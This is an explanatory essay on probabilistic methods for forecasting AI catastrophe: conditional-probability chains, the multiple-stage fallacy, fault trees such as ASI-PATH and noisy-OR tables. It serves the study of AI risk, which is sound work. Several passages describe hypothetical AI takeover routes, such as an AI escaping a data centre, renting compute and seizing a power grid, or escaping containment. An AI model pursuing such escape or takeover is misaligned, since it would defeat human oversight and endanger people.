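Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied ten steps. They were entering an essay contest on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the organisers defined as AI that can quickly and affordably learn nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges' own probabilities of AGI by 2043 ran from about 10 to 45 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders arrived at 0.4 percent from these factors:

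- people invent the algorithms: 60 percent
- they find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans do: 40 percent
- the cost of running AGI (inference) falls below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person: 16 percent
- people invent cheap, capable robots and produce them at scale: 60 percent
- production of chips and electrical power expands massively: 46 percent
- regulation doesn't derail progress: 70 percent
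- AI itself doesn't cause a delay: 90 percent
- wars don't derail progress: 70 percent
- pandemics don't: 90 percent
- severe depressions don't: 95 percent

The lowest figure, for inference cost, came from a comparison with the brain. They estimated the brain's computation at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations per second and thought it 80 percent likely that AGI would need something within a factor of 10,000 of that. They judged 2023 computer hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expected its cost-efficiency to improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years.

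Suppose a reader, in light of progress since 2023, sets the probabilities of the steps on algorithms and inference cost to 1 and leaves the other eight unchanged. The total rises from 0.4 to 4.2 percent. Setting the fast-learning step to 1 as well raises it to 10.4 percent. The total stays that low in large part because the probabilities of avoiding the five kinds of derailment multiply to 0.38.

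But fast progress on the early steps is a reason to raise those five probabilities too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got the figure for depressions by assuming one every 200 years, so a 10 percent chance in 20 years, and a 50 percent chance that it delays AGI past 2043. If the technical steps are finished by 2033, there is only half as much time for a depression to happen first, and it would have to delay AGI by ten years to matter. The same goes for wars and pandemics.

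Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this type of criticism. They admitted that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that they had conditioned properly and left out no parallel routes. Conditioning can raise or lower a step's probability. In a world on course for AGI, they expected chip factories to be built much faster than in 2023, but also a higher risk of war, as countries without AGI saw their economic and military position collapsing.

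### The multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known objection to long chains comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the method the multiple-stage fallacy in a 2016 Facebook post. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver named six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to the "endgame" (listed in the wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy*), and gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance of surviving each. Six 50 percent chances multiply to 1.6 percent.

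By late March 2016 Trump had survived four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance that he would survive the last two, while prediction markets put it at about 75 percent. According to the entry, a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015, since Trump surprised many people. The weaker assumption was that a candidate who had survived four stages would face no better than even odds at the fifth.

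Yudkowsky blames three habits for making the multiplied probability too low. First, people don't update enough on the earlier steps having happened. Even forecasters who know the chain rule find this hard, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their minds less than watching him win them. Second, people avoid high probabilities. The market price implied about 90 percent for one remaining stage and 80 percent for the other, which would have sounded overconfident without a market to support it. If forecasters never go above 70 percent, adding steps will make any outcome look unlikely. Third, people forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage, so some of the listed steps may be unnecessary.

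He was harsher about Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman answered that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter made a good point against Kaufman. His figures gave a person only about a 3 percent chance of getting frozen and staying frozen properly. If that did happen, the most likely reason would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would make almost every later obstacle smaller. Another commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the best forecasters there broke questions into stages all the time.

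Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, applied the objection to Carlsmith's estimate. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith had tried versions with six and three premises, and his estimate of 5 percent lies between those two figures. Soares feared that the format had produced it. He gave the three premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He then got 69 percent from the six-premise version, and suspected that he had made the same mistake. Some of that drop is legitimate, because the longer list rules out a few scenarios that the shorter one allows.

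The comparison with 1 in 2ⁿ isn't strong evidence that the number of steps determined Carlsmith's answer. If it had, his three-premise version should have come out about eight times as high as the six-premise one. Instead it came out at 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or 4.6 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for the six-premise version. But this doesn't show that the number of steps had no influence, since he chose the figures to be consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The figures also aren't quite consistent, because the shorter argument drops a requirement and so its probability can't be lower than that of the longer one.

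Soares's remedy was to write the hopeful case as a chain too. Perhaps humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers take it seriously. Multiplying his purely illustrative probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent for these conditions gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith found this helpful but replied that survival might not require all three. The objection that a chain can miss other routes to its outcome therefore applies to chains that end well too.

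### Carlsmith's defence and the opposite error

Carlsmith agreed with much of this. His report had already warned that people may fail to update on earlier premises and that the number of premises can distort the final estimate. But he argued that some claims do have many separate requirements. If someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, multiplying the probabilities is the right method. A forecaster therefore has to judge how many separate requirements a claim has and can't rely on a rule about the length of the list instead.

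Carlsmith advises forecasters to make an underlying cause a premise when several steps share it. If Trump's chances at every stage depend on whether he is a very effective campaigner, the forecaster should estimate that first, while allowing for the chance that he wins without being one. For his own argument, Carlsmith suggested premises about the speed of AI progress and how competently society responds. He was also considering a higher probability for the step from a trillion dollars of damage to total disempowerment, because a world that suffers the first may well be heading for the second. He didn't think that routes missing from the chain accounted for more than half of the risk.

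Forecasting an outcome directly, without a chain, can lead to the opposite error of overestimating its probability. As Carlsmith notes in the report, a direct forecast can hide how many things the outcome requires. Adding details to a story makes it easier to picture but lowers its probability. Suppose an AI system copies itself out of a data centre, steals money, rents computers with it, hires people who don't know whom they are working for and seizes a power grid before anyone reacts. A reader who pictures this as a single event might give it a probability of 30 percent, but it has at least five steps, which would have to average about 79 percent each to justify that estimate.

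The chain rule is a theorem, so errors come from the probabilities people put into it, not from the multiplication. To catch these errors, a forecaster can start with a late step, write a paragraph about a world in which all the earlier steps have happened, and only then estimate the late step's probability. The forecaster can also merge two adjacent steps and estimate their combined probability from scratch. If this changes the overall probability much, at least one of the original estimates was wrong.

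### Uncertainty about each step

So far each step has had a single probability, although Carlsmith's range of 1 to 40 percent shows how unsure a forecaster can be. Suppose a chain has two steps, and the forecaster thinks the right probability for each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the other. The four possible products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Their mean is 0.25, the same as multiplying the two steps' averages of 0.5, but their median is only 0.09. One low value is enough to make the product low, because no probability exceeds 1 and so the product can't be higher than its lowest factor.

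*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) bases its analysis of AI catastrophe on this effect. Bates, a health economist, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. He based the questions on Carlsmith's premises, but assumed that somebody invents AGI and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately use it to cause.

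| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
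| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Respondents' direct estimate of the whole | 23.2% | 39.1% |

In both columns of the table, the product is lower than the direct estimate, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but not dramatically lower. The experts were much more pessimistic than the whole group about stopping an AI system that was trying to take over, but their estimates were close to the group's on most of the other steps.

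To represent the uncertainty, Bates took one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers and repeated this 5,000 times. About 51 percent of the products were below 3 percent, so the median was just under 3 percent, and about 5 percent of the products were 50 percent or higher. Bates's headline figure of 1.6 percent is a geometric mean of the odds, a kind of average that a few products close to zero can lower greatly. The ordinary mean was about 9.6 percent.

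The ordinary mean is the better summary for someone who has to bet or set policy on whether the catastrophe happens. The forecaster in the two-step example should put the probability of both steps happening at 0.25, not 0.09, because the mean includes the chance that the true probability is 0.81. Uncertainty about the steps doesn't lower this mean as long as the draws are independent. The apparent fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent comes from how Bates averaged. Bates also used geometric means of odds for the separate steps, where the method gave extra weight to answers close to 100 percent.

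Bates cared more about the spread of the estimates than the headline figure, and argued that funders should find out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world before choosing a strategy. The advice is sensible, but the spread comes from disagreement among the 42 people surveyed. It would be narrow if they all made the same mistake, and Bates lists this reliance on the survey as a weakness.

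The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, and Bates called the method "incredibly brittle" to correlated steps. A single run could combine an optimist's answer on one step with a pessimist's on the next, but people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about others. After readers of the essay raised this, Bates multiplied together each respondent's own six answers. The ordinary mean rose from 9.6 to 17.3 percent, and the geometric mean from 1.6 to 2.3 percent. Anyone running such a simulation should therefore keep each person's answers together, or at least report both results.

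## Causes joined by AND and OR

A fault tree can show many routes to an outcome, while chains are often criticised for showing only one. The analyst puts the unwanted outcome, called the top event, at the top and writes beneath it the events that could cause it. The analyst then does the same for each of those events, stopping at basic events, which need no further breakdown. A gate links each event to the ones below it and determines whether it occurs based on which of them occur.

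Engineers have drawn such trees since the early 1960s, according to *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023). In one of the paper's examples, a pipeline corrodes if it contains water AND its contents are acidic, and the contents are acidic if hydrogen sulphide OR oxygen OR carbon dioxide is present.

### What each gate does to the probabilities

Suppose a gang has two ways into a hospital's network. It can trick an employee into giving away a password, which works with probability 0.3, or exploit a flaw in a server, which works with probability 0.4. The gang's overall chance of getting in depends on how the two routes combine.

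With an AND gate, the gang needs both the password and the flaw. Perhaps the password opens only the email system, and the flaw gives control of everything else. If the two are independent, the probability that the gang has both is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

With an OR gate, the gang can try both and needs only one to succeed. It fails only if both fail, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58.

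With a choice gate, either route would be enough but the gang can try only one, for example because a failed attempt leads the hospital to disconnect its network. The probability of success is 0.3 or 0.4 depending on which route the gang picks, and 0.35 if it tosses a coin. Using an OR gate here would overstate the risk by at least 45 percent. But if the gang could find out in advance which route would work, perhaps by rehearsing on a copy of the network, its chance would rise to 0.58 even with a single attempt.

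| Gate | The gang gets in if | Probability if the routes are independent | Possible range without that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | both routes work | 0.12 | 0 to 0.3 |
| OR | at least one route works | 0.58 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Choice | the route it tries works | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.4 |

The last column shows how much the results depend on assuming independence. If the password trick works only at hospitals that also have the flawed server, the AND gate gives 0.3, which is 2.5 times the figure under independence. The choice gate isn't affected, because the gang never tries the second route.

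Nicoletti and colleagues also describe a voting gate, which is triggered when at least k of its n inputs occur. Suppose a hospital must turn ambulances away when at least two of its three emergency systems are down, and each is down with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The probability that it turns ambulances away is 0.028, compared with 0.271 if one system being down were enough and 0.001 if all three had to be down.

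A fault tree is a special case of a Bayesian network. Each gate is a conditional probability table that contains only zeros and ones, so the states of the basic events determine the state of every event above them.

### Minimal cut sets

Suppose the hospital patches its server, which cuts the probability of that route to 0.1, and that even a successful break-in closes the hospital only if its backups fail. The gang can try both routes. The basic events, again independent, are:

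- A: the backups fail (0.2)
- B: the password trick works (0.3)
- D: the server flaw works (0.1)

The top event is A AND (B OR D). Its probability is 0.2 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.2 × 0.37 = 0.074.

In a tree with hundreds of events, analysts usually look for the minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller group within it would do so. Here the minimal cut sets are {A, B}, with probability 0.06, and {A, D}, with probability 0.02. Adding these probabilities gives 0.08, which is too high because it counts twice the case where all three events occur. That case has probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006, and subtracting it once gives the correct 0.074.

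Treating the cut sets as independent routes joined by OR gives 1 − 0.94 × 0.98 = 0.0788, which is also too high. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)* that cut sets aren't normally independent, because the same basic event may belong to several of them.

These errors hardly matter for reactor parts that seldom fail, but forecasts about AI often use much larger probabilities. If B had a probability of 0.9 and D had a probability of 0.8, the probabilities of the cut sets would add up to 0.34. The probability of closure can't be that high, because the hospital closes only if the backups fail, which has a probability of 0.2. The correct figure is 0.196.

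Cut sets are useful even without numbers. If a cut set contains only one event, that event alone is enough to cause the disaster. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn in NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* against looking only for dramatic single failures, because combinations of common and nearly harmless events are often more dangerous. The analyst can also list the minimal path sets, the smallest groups of basic events that would guarantee safety if none of them occurred. The hospital has two, so it can prevent the disaster either by keeping its backups working or by blocking both ways in.

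### ASI-PATH

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree to lay out one family of AI disasters. In these scenarios, people build a seed AI, which can improve its own hardware or software. Its successive versions "take off" and become an artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction.

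The top event is the catastrophe. Below it, an AND gate joins two events: an ASI gains the decisive advantage, and its actions are unsafe. Barrett and Baum assume for the sake of the model that losing control to an ASI isn't a catastrophe in itself, so the first event alone doesn't trigger the top one. Each of the two then needs three conditions, which makes six that must all hold:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
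- Somebody creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails, meaning that no measure stops the AI from gaining the decisive advantage.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely.

The lower layers of the graph add alternatives. A seed AI might have a new design, copy a whole human brain or be of some other type. Copying a brain requires scanning it, translating the scan into digital form and simulating the brain. Takeoff can be soft or hard (too fast for anyone to intervene). Containment fails if nobody tries to contain the finished superintelligence or if it escapes.

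The branch on safe goals is the most detailed. The developers might try to prove mathematically before launch that the goals will stay safe, train the AI towards safe goals during takeoff, or try something else. Each approach can fail in five ways: nobody attempts it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can happen before or during takeoff, so the branch has 30 basic events.

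Barrett and Baum also draw a second version of the goal-safety branch, organised by specific safety measures. They didn't know whether one good measure would be enough or whether all were necessary, so they labelled two of its gates "AND/OR?". The choice of gate can greatly change the result. If there are four measures to build in before launch, each failing independently with probability 0.3, and any one of them is enough, this part of the plan fails with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent. If all four are necessary, it fails with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version of the gate, and an even split would give 38 percent. That average doesn't show the main finding, that learning which gate is right would be far more useful than refining the 0.3.

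Another gate is unintentionally ambiguous. The paper states that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail or if containment of the superintelligence fails. It then describes this as the AI taking off and then not being contained, which is an AND. The AND fits the paper's definition of containment better, because there is no superintelligence to contain if the AI never takes off, and an AI that takes off but stays confined doesn't gain the advantage. If the two conditions were independent and each had a 50 percent chance of failing, the probability that containment fails would be 75 percent with an OR and 25 percent with an AND.

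ASI-PATH also borrows decision nodes from influence diagrams, with arrows to the events that each intervention could affect:

- Review boards for risky research could stop some seed AI projects and require others to use containment.
- Support for safety research could reduce every one of the 30 ways for goal safety to fail.
- Enhancing human abilities could help people keep up with a soft takeoff.
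- Confinement, such as allowing the AI only to answer questions, could make escape harder.
- Enforcement, in which other AIs hold the dangerous one back, could do the same.

Each arrow goes to a basic event instead of the whole branch, because an intervention may work better on some events than on others. For example, a review board might easily find a large project to build a partly brain-like AI but miss an AI that emerges from existing computer networks.

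Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to the tree. They thought many of the parameters were so uncertain that estimating them rigorously would take significant research beyond the paper's scope, though they hoped someone would do it. Without probabilities, the tree can still show what to watch and where one might intervene, but not whether the catastrophe is likely or which intervention would help most.

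Simply multiplying six separate probability estimates would ignore how the conditions depend on each other. A hard takeoff leaves people no time to intervene or to train the AI as it grows, so containment and goal safety would tend to fail together. The date of the seed AI may affect them in opposite ways, since an early one might take off more slowly and so be easier to contain, but would leave less time to work out how to make its goals safe. The sixth condition, that deterrence fails, almost follows from the failure of containment. Barrett and Baum cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that nobody could deter an ASI that already had a decisive advantage, in which case deterrence adds almost nothing to safety.

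### Must many things go wrong, or many things go right?

Like Carlsmith's chain, the six AND conditions can make an ASI catastrophe look improbable. Others think an OR structure is closer to the truth. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if the disaster needs all of several conditions, so the disaster can be no more likely than the least likely condition. A model is disjunctive if any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition.

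Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* lists alternatives of this kind, including ways for an AI to become dangerously capable, gain autonomy and acquire a strategic advantage. Many are alternative ways to complete the same stage, so they could fit into a chain as OR gates that make its steps more likely.

Soares went further under his username in So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI above 90 percent within our lifetimes and argued that survival is the outcome with the long list of requirements. They fall into three groups:

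- The state of the world must allow a good outcome. For example, some workable plan for using AGI safely must exist, and a leading developer must adopt it and have time to carry it out.
- Researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and must spot every lethal difficulty early enough to fix it.
- The developer itself must function well. It must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and it must not leak the technology or split into rival groups.

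The full list has about 15 items. If each had a 90 percent chance of going right, independently of the rest, humanity would have only a 21 percent chance of surviving.

Soares recognised that his objection to Carlsmith's list of steps could be raised here too. He agreed that the requirements are correlated, mainly through humanity's competence, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. Adding more requirements could not push the chance of survival below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thought that probability was small, citing the US government's early response to COVID-19, which included a ban on private testing. He also conceded that some requirements could substitute for others, since a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run developer.

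A commenter, titotal, pointed out that the argument assumes an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. Adding that premise puts an AND gate above all the ORs, so the chance of ruin can't exceed the probability the reader gives the premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human reasoning is so limited that the premise is very likely true. His reply is a reason to give the premise a high probability, but the premise still belongs in the tree. Another commenter objected that AGI might be further off than Soares supposed, or that early accidents might prompt a huge effort to prevent disaster.

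### Redrawing the same facts

A disjunctive model of disaster can be restated as a conjunctive model of survival. If survival needs good governance AND aligned AI AND a well-run developer, then disaster follows from bad governance OR misaligned AI OR a badly run developer. Restating the model swaps ANDs with ORs and replaces every event with its opposite, but doesn't change the probability of disaster. Engineers do this routinely, and Stamatelatos and colleagues describe the success tree as the logical complement of the fault tree.

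So the drawing can't settle the dispute. The substantive disagreement is over whether one safeguard is enough. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, have four layers of protection, any one of which would save humanity:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
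- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

All four layers must fail for humanity to be destroyed. A strong optimist who gives each layer a 90 percent chance of working, given that the earlier ones have failed, gets a probability of destruction of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10 percent chance gets 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, and someone who gives each 50 percent gets about 6 percent. Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who gives each layer a 5 to 25 percent chance, and report a probability of destruction between roughly 24 and 81 percent. The lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent.

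As in Carlsmith's chain, any dependence goes into the conditional estimates. For example, success in one layer can make another less likely to work. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

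An invented example shows how the gate and the dependence interact. Each of Soares's three groups has a 50 percent chance of going right. In the first column of figures below, humanity needs all three, as Soares thinks. In the second, any one would save it, as with the layers in *AI Survival Stories*. In the middle row, there is a 20 percent chance that humanity is competent. If it is, each group has a 90 percent chance of going right, and if it isn't, each has a 40 percent chance. Each group's overall chance is still 50 percent.

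| How the three are related | Ruin if any failure is enough | Ruin only if all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Partly dependent, through humanity's competence | 80.3% | 17.3% |
| All succeed or all fail together | 50% | 50% |

If the groups are independent, changing the gate from AND to OR multiplies the risk by seven. If they always succeed or fail together, the gate makes no difference. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk in an OR model and understates it in an AND model, at least under this common kind of dependence.

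A model can also use both gates. *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a reply to Soares, uses AND for the conditions that lead a single AGI project to disaster and OR across projects, since any one of them could cause disaster. For the first project to end in doom, the AGI must have incentives to take over (35 percent), its developers must fail to align it (25 percent), it must gain access to real-world resources (75 percent) and it must be powerful enough to succeed (80 percent). Each probability is conditional on the earlier conditions being met, and their product is 5.25 percent. The essay's overall estimate is higher, about 25 percent, because people will probably build many AGIs.

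That jump depends on how the projects are related. If each project independently had the first one's risk, the total risk would be 28 percent for six projects and 93 percent for 50. If all the projects had the same outcome, the total would stay at 5.25 percent however many there were. According to the essay, outcomes are likely to be highly correlated and later projects safer, which is why its total is about 25 percent despite a very large number of AGIs. The essay doesn't show the calculation, so readers can't check how much correlation it assumes.

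A similar dispute arose over an estimate by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who put the chance that misaligned AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of human control at 2.6 percent. He multiplied the chances that people build superintelligent agents (90 percent), that ordinary training doesn't align them (30 percent), that better methods don't either (30 percent), that near misses don't lead to a shutdown (40 percent) and that the AI is able to defeat humanity (80 percent). Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that this leaves out other routes, such as people deliberately misusing an AI that obeys them. Bentham's Bulldog had put misuse at 8 percent elsewhere in the same review. Joining the two risks with an OR gate gives about 10 percent, four times the 2.6 percent estimate.

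Harms also gave an example of the same mistake in the pessimistic direction. Someone might reason that surviving superintelligence for a century requires surviving 2026, then 2027 and so on, and give each year a 99 percent chance of survival, which sounds generous. Multiplying these chances gives a 63 percent chance of destruction over the century, even though the forecaster knows nothing specific about a distant year such as 2093.

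Most real disasters will need a tree with both AND and OR gates. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject multiplying the same factors, such as capability, autonomy and access, for every route to disaster, because different routes have different requirements. A terrorist could do great harm with an AI that has little autonomy, whereas an AI acting against its developers' wishes would need a good deal of it. They also warn that blocking one route lowers the risk of that route only, so an analyst has to check for alternatives and for weaknesses that several routes share. In a fault tree, the analyst would put an OR gate over the routes and AND gates within each, and enter any shared weakness as the same basic event wherever it appears. The two sides of the dispute could then at least argue about particular gates and probabilities.

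### What gates can't express

Every event in an ordinary fault tree either happens or doesn't. If the hospital's backups restore 60 percent of its files, the analyst has to call that a success or a failure, even though a hospital that can read its patients' allergies but not their X-rays has only partly recovered. ASI-PATH has the same problem with containment, because containing the AI for six months before it escapes may give people enough time to fix its goals. The analyst can split an event into several levels, but each level needs its own place in the tree.

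These gates also can't represent degree. An OR gate gives the same result whether one attack succeeds or ten do, although ten might exhaust the staff who repair the damage. A voting gate can count failures up to a threshold, but it can't make closure gradually more likely as failures increase.

An AND gate also ignores the order of events. Suppose the hospital will disconnect its backups from the network sometime this year. The gang can corrupt them only if it breaks in before then, but both events happen either way, so the gate gives the same output. Engineers have extended fault trees to handle order. Nicoletti and colleagues mention a priority AND gate, whose output depends on the order of its inputs, and the NASA handbook has a chapter on dynamic fault trees, which cover events whose sequence matters.

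An AND gate can mislead an analyst when causes must happen at the same time, even if their order doesn't matter. Suppose the backups are certain to be out of action for one random week of the year, and a gang is certain to be inside the network for one random week. Each event has a probability of 1 for the year, so an AND gate gives the hospital's closure a probability of 1 too. But the hospital closes only if both fall in the same week, which has a 1 in 52 chance, or about 2 percent. The analyst could define the overlap as a single event, but would then have to work out its probability outside the tree.

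## Causes that only raise the odds of an outcome

A ransomware attack often fails to close a hospital, and hospitals sometimes close for other reasons. The attack is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a closure, so the strict gates of a fault tree can't represent it. It only makes a closure more likely, as do a flood and a botched software update. In a risk graph, these causes form a converging structure, and the closure's conditional probability table needs a probability, usually strictly between 0 and 1, for every combination of them.

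### Which numbers experts can judge

Three yes-or-no causes have eight combinations, and each further cause doubles the number. Ten causes need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, which would take an expert about 34 hours at two minutes each. Extra states also increase the number. In general, it is the product of the parents' numbers of states, multiplied by one less than the child's number of states (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025, *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*). If every node has three states, three parents require 54 probabilities and four require 162. In a study of British pollinators, reanalysed in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025), the modellers had planned more than two states for each parent but reduced the number so that ten experts could finish in time.

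Some of the questions are also very hard to answer. Das points out in *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* that experts tend to judge a probability by how easily they can recall or imagine the outcome. His example is the efficiency of a small company, which depends on morale, training and management, each with five levels, so the table has 125 rows. An expert can picture a company where all three are poor, but superb morale among untrained staff with incompetent managers is so odd that the expert must first revise their idea of how companies work. Experts also tire, so the answers they give at the start and end of a long session are seldom consistent.

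For the hospital, an expert can probably judge the chance of closure in an ordinary year, in a year with one of the ten causes, and perhaps in a year with a familiar pair. But nobody has experienced a year with a particular six of the ten. *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009) reports that experts without statistical training struggle with the idea of conditional probability, and recommends asking them about only one condition at a time. The modeller then needs a rule for calculating the other rows from the experts' answers.

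### Noisy-OR

The best-known rule is the noisy-OR, in which each present cause has its own independent chance of producing the outcome. Suppose an attack closes the hospital with probability 0.3, a flood with probability 0.2 and a failed software update with probability 0.1. These probabilities are called the strengths of the causes. The modeller also adds a leak of 0.02, which is the probability that something missing from the graph closes the hospital.

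The formula follows from asking how the hospital could stay open. If all three causes are present, each must fail to close it, and so must everything outside the graph. The probabilities of these failures are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.98, and since they are independent, we can multiply them:

P(stays open) = 0.98 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.494

P(closes) = 1 − 0.494 = 0.506

In general:

P(outcome given the present causes) = 1 − (1 − leak) × the product of (1 − strength) over those causes

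Four numbers thus fill all eight rows:

| Causes present | Probability of closure |
|---|---|
| none | 0.020 |
| update | 0.118 |
| flood | 0.216 |
| attack | 0.314 |
| flood and update | 0.294 |
| attack and update | 0.383 |
| attack and flood | 0.451 |
| all three | 0.506 |

Adding the strengths and the leak would give 0.62 for the last row, which is too high for the same reason that adding up cut set probabilities gives too high a total. With ten causes, the modeller needs 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

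The wording of the question matters because an expert asked for the chance of closure in a year with an attack and none of the other listed causes will include the leak in the answer. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) corrects for this by dividing each (1 − answer) by (1 − leak) before multiplying. If 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 were answers to questions worded this way, the probability with all three causes would be 0.475, not 0.506. With a leak of 0.1, the gap would be much wider, with a probability of 0.378 after the correction and 0.546 without it.

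Henrion tested the noisy-OR rule on a network about diseased apple trees. A plant pathologist had estimated the chance of harmful late-season growth as 0.1 normally, 0.6 after a warm autumn, 0.8 after late pruning and 0.9 after both. The rule gives 0.91 for the fourth figure when calculated from the first three. For a symptom with three possible causes, two of them graded by severity, the rule needed five numbers instead of 18, and its largest error was 0.15.

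The noisy-MAX extends the rule to outcomes with several levels, giving the outcome the highest level that any one cause produces. Pradhan, Provan and colleagues (2013), in *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks*, used it in a network of liver and bile-duct disease with 448 nodes and 908 arrows. They had to assess only about 560 probabilities, partly because they could convert the strengths of the arrows from an existing medical knowledge base. The rule is less reliable elsewhere. Blomaard and colleagues cite a study of three networks in which the noisy-MAX fitted up to half of the probability tables well in two of them.

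### What the formula assumes

The noisy-OR assumes that each cause acts through its own mechanism and that these mechanisms work or fail independently. Das repeats Pearl's example of a burglar alarm that either a burglar or an earthquake can set off. The assumption is easy to accept in this case because burglars and earthquakes have so little to do with each other.

The causes don't have to be independent. A storm may cause both a flood and a power cut that makes the software update fail. The formula still holds if the flood's chance of closing the hospital is the same whether or not the update fails.

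Drury and colleagues call the assumption "excessively strong" for most real systems. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) uses the noisy-OR to model diseases, acknowledging that causes probably interact but treating the formula as a good approximation. The approximation may be reasonable for many diseases, but for AI risks it can be wrong by a large factor.

Suppose experts estimate that a criminal gang has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing serious harm if it has neither access to its victims' networks nor a model that can attack them, a 4 percent chance if it has only one of these, and a 40 percent chance if it has both. The noisy-OR with Henrion's correction gives 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 / 0.99, or about 7 percent, for a gang with both. An analyst who asked only about single causes and used this formula would understate the most important probability in the table almost sixfold.

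The noisy-OR formula can also overestimate the probability of an outcome. If two hacking tools each succeed with probability 0.3 but exploit the same flaw, a gang with both still has a 0.3 chance of success, while the formula gives 0.51.

Adding a cause to a noisy-OR can never lower the probability of the outcome, so the formula is a poor fit for constraints. Scarce compute, for example, may prevent harm that a dangerous model would otherwise do. The analyst could rename the node "plentiful compute" and treat it as a cause, but the formula would then let plentiful compute cause harm even if nobody had a dangerous model to run on it.

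### Rules for causes that work together

One remedy is to apply the noisy-OR to groups of causes. Drury and colleagues put causes that interact into one shared mechanism, combine them with a simple rule such as AND or OR, and assume independence only between mechanisms. Capability and access could form one mechanism that works only when both are present, while floods have their own. Experts then mostly have to say what each mechanism requires, which they find easier than giving probabilities. A strict AND would ignore the extra risk from capability or access alone, but the modeller can account for this by adding some noise to the rule.

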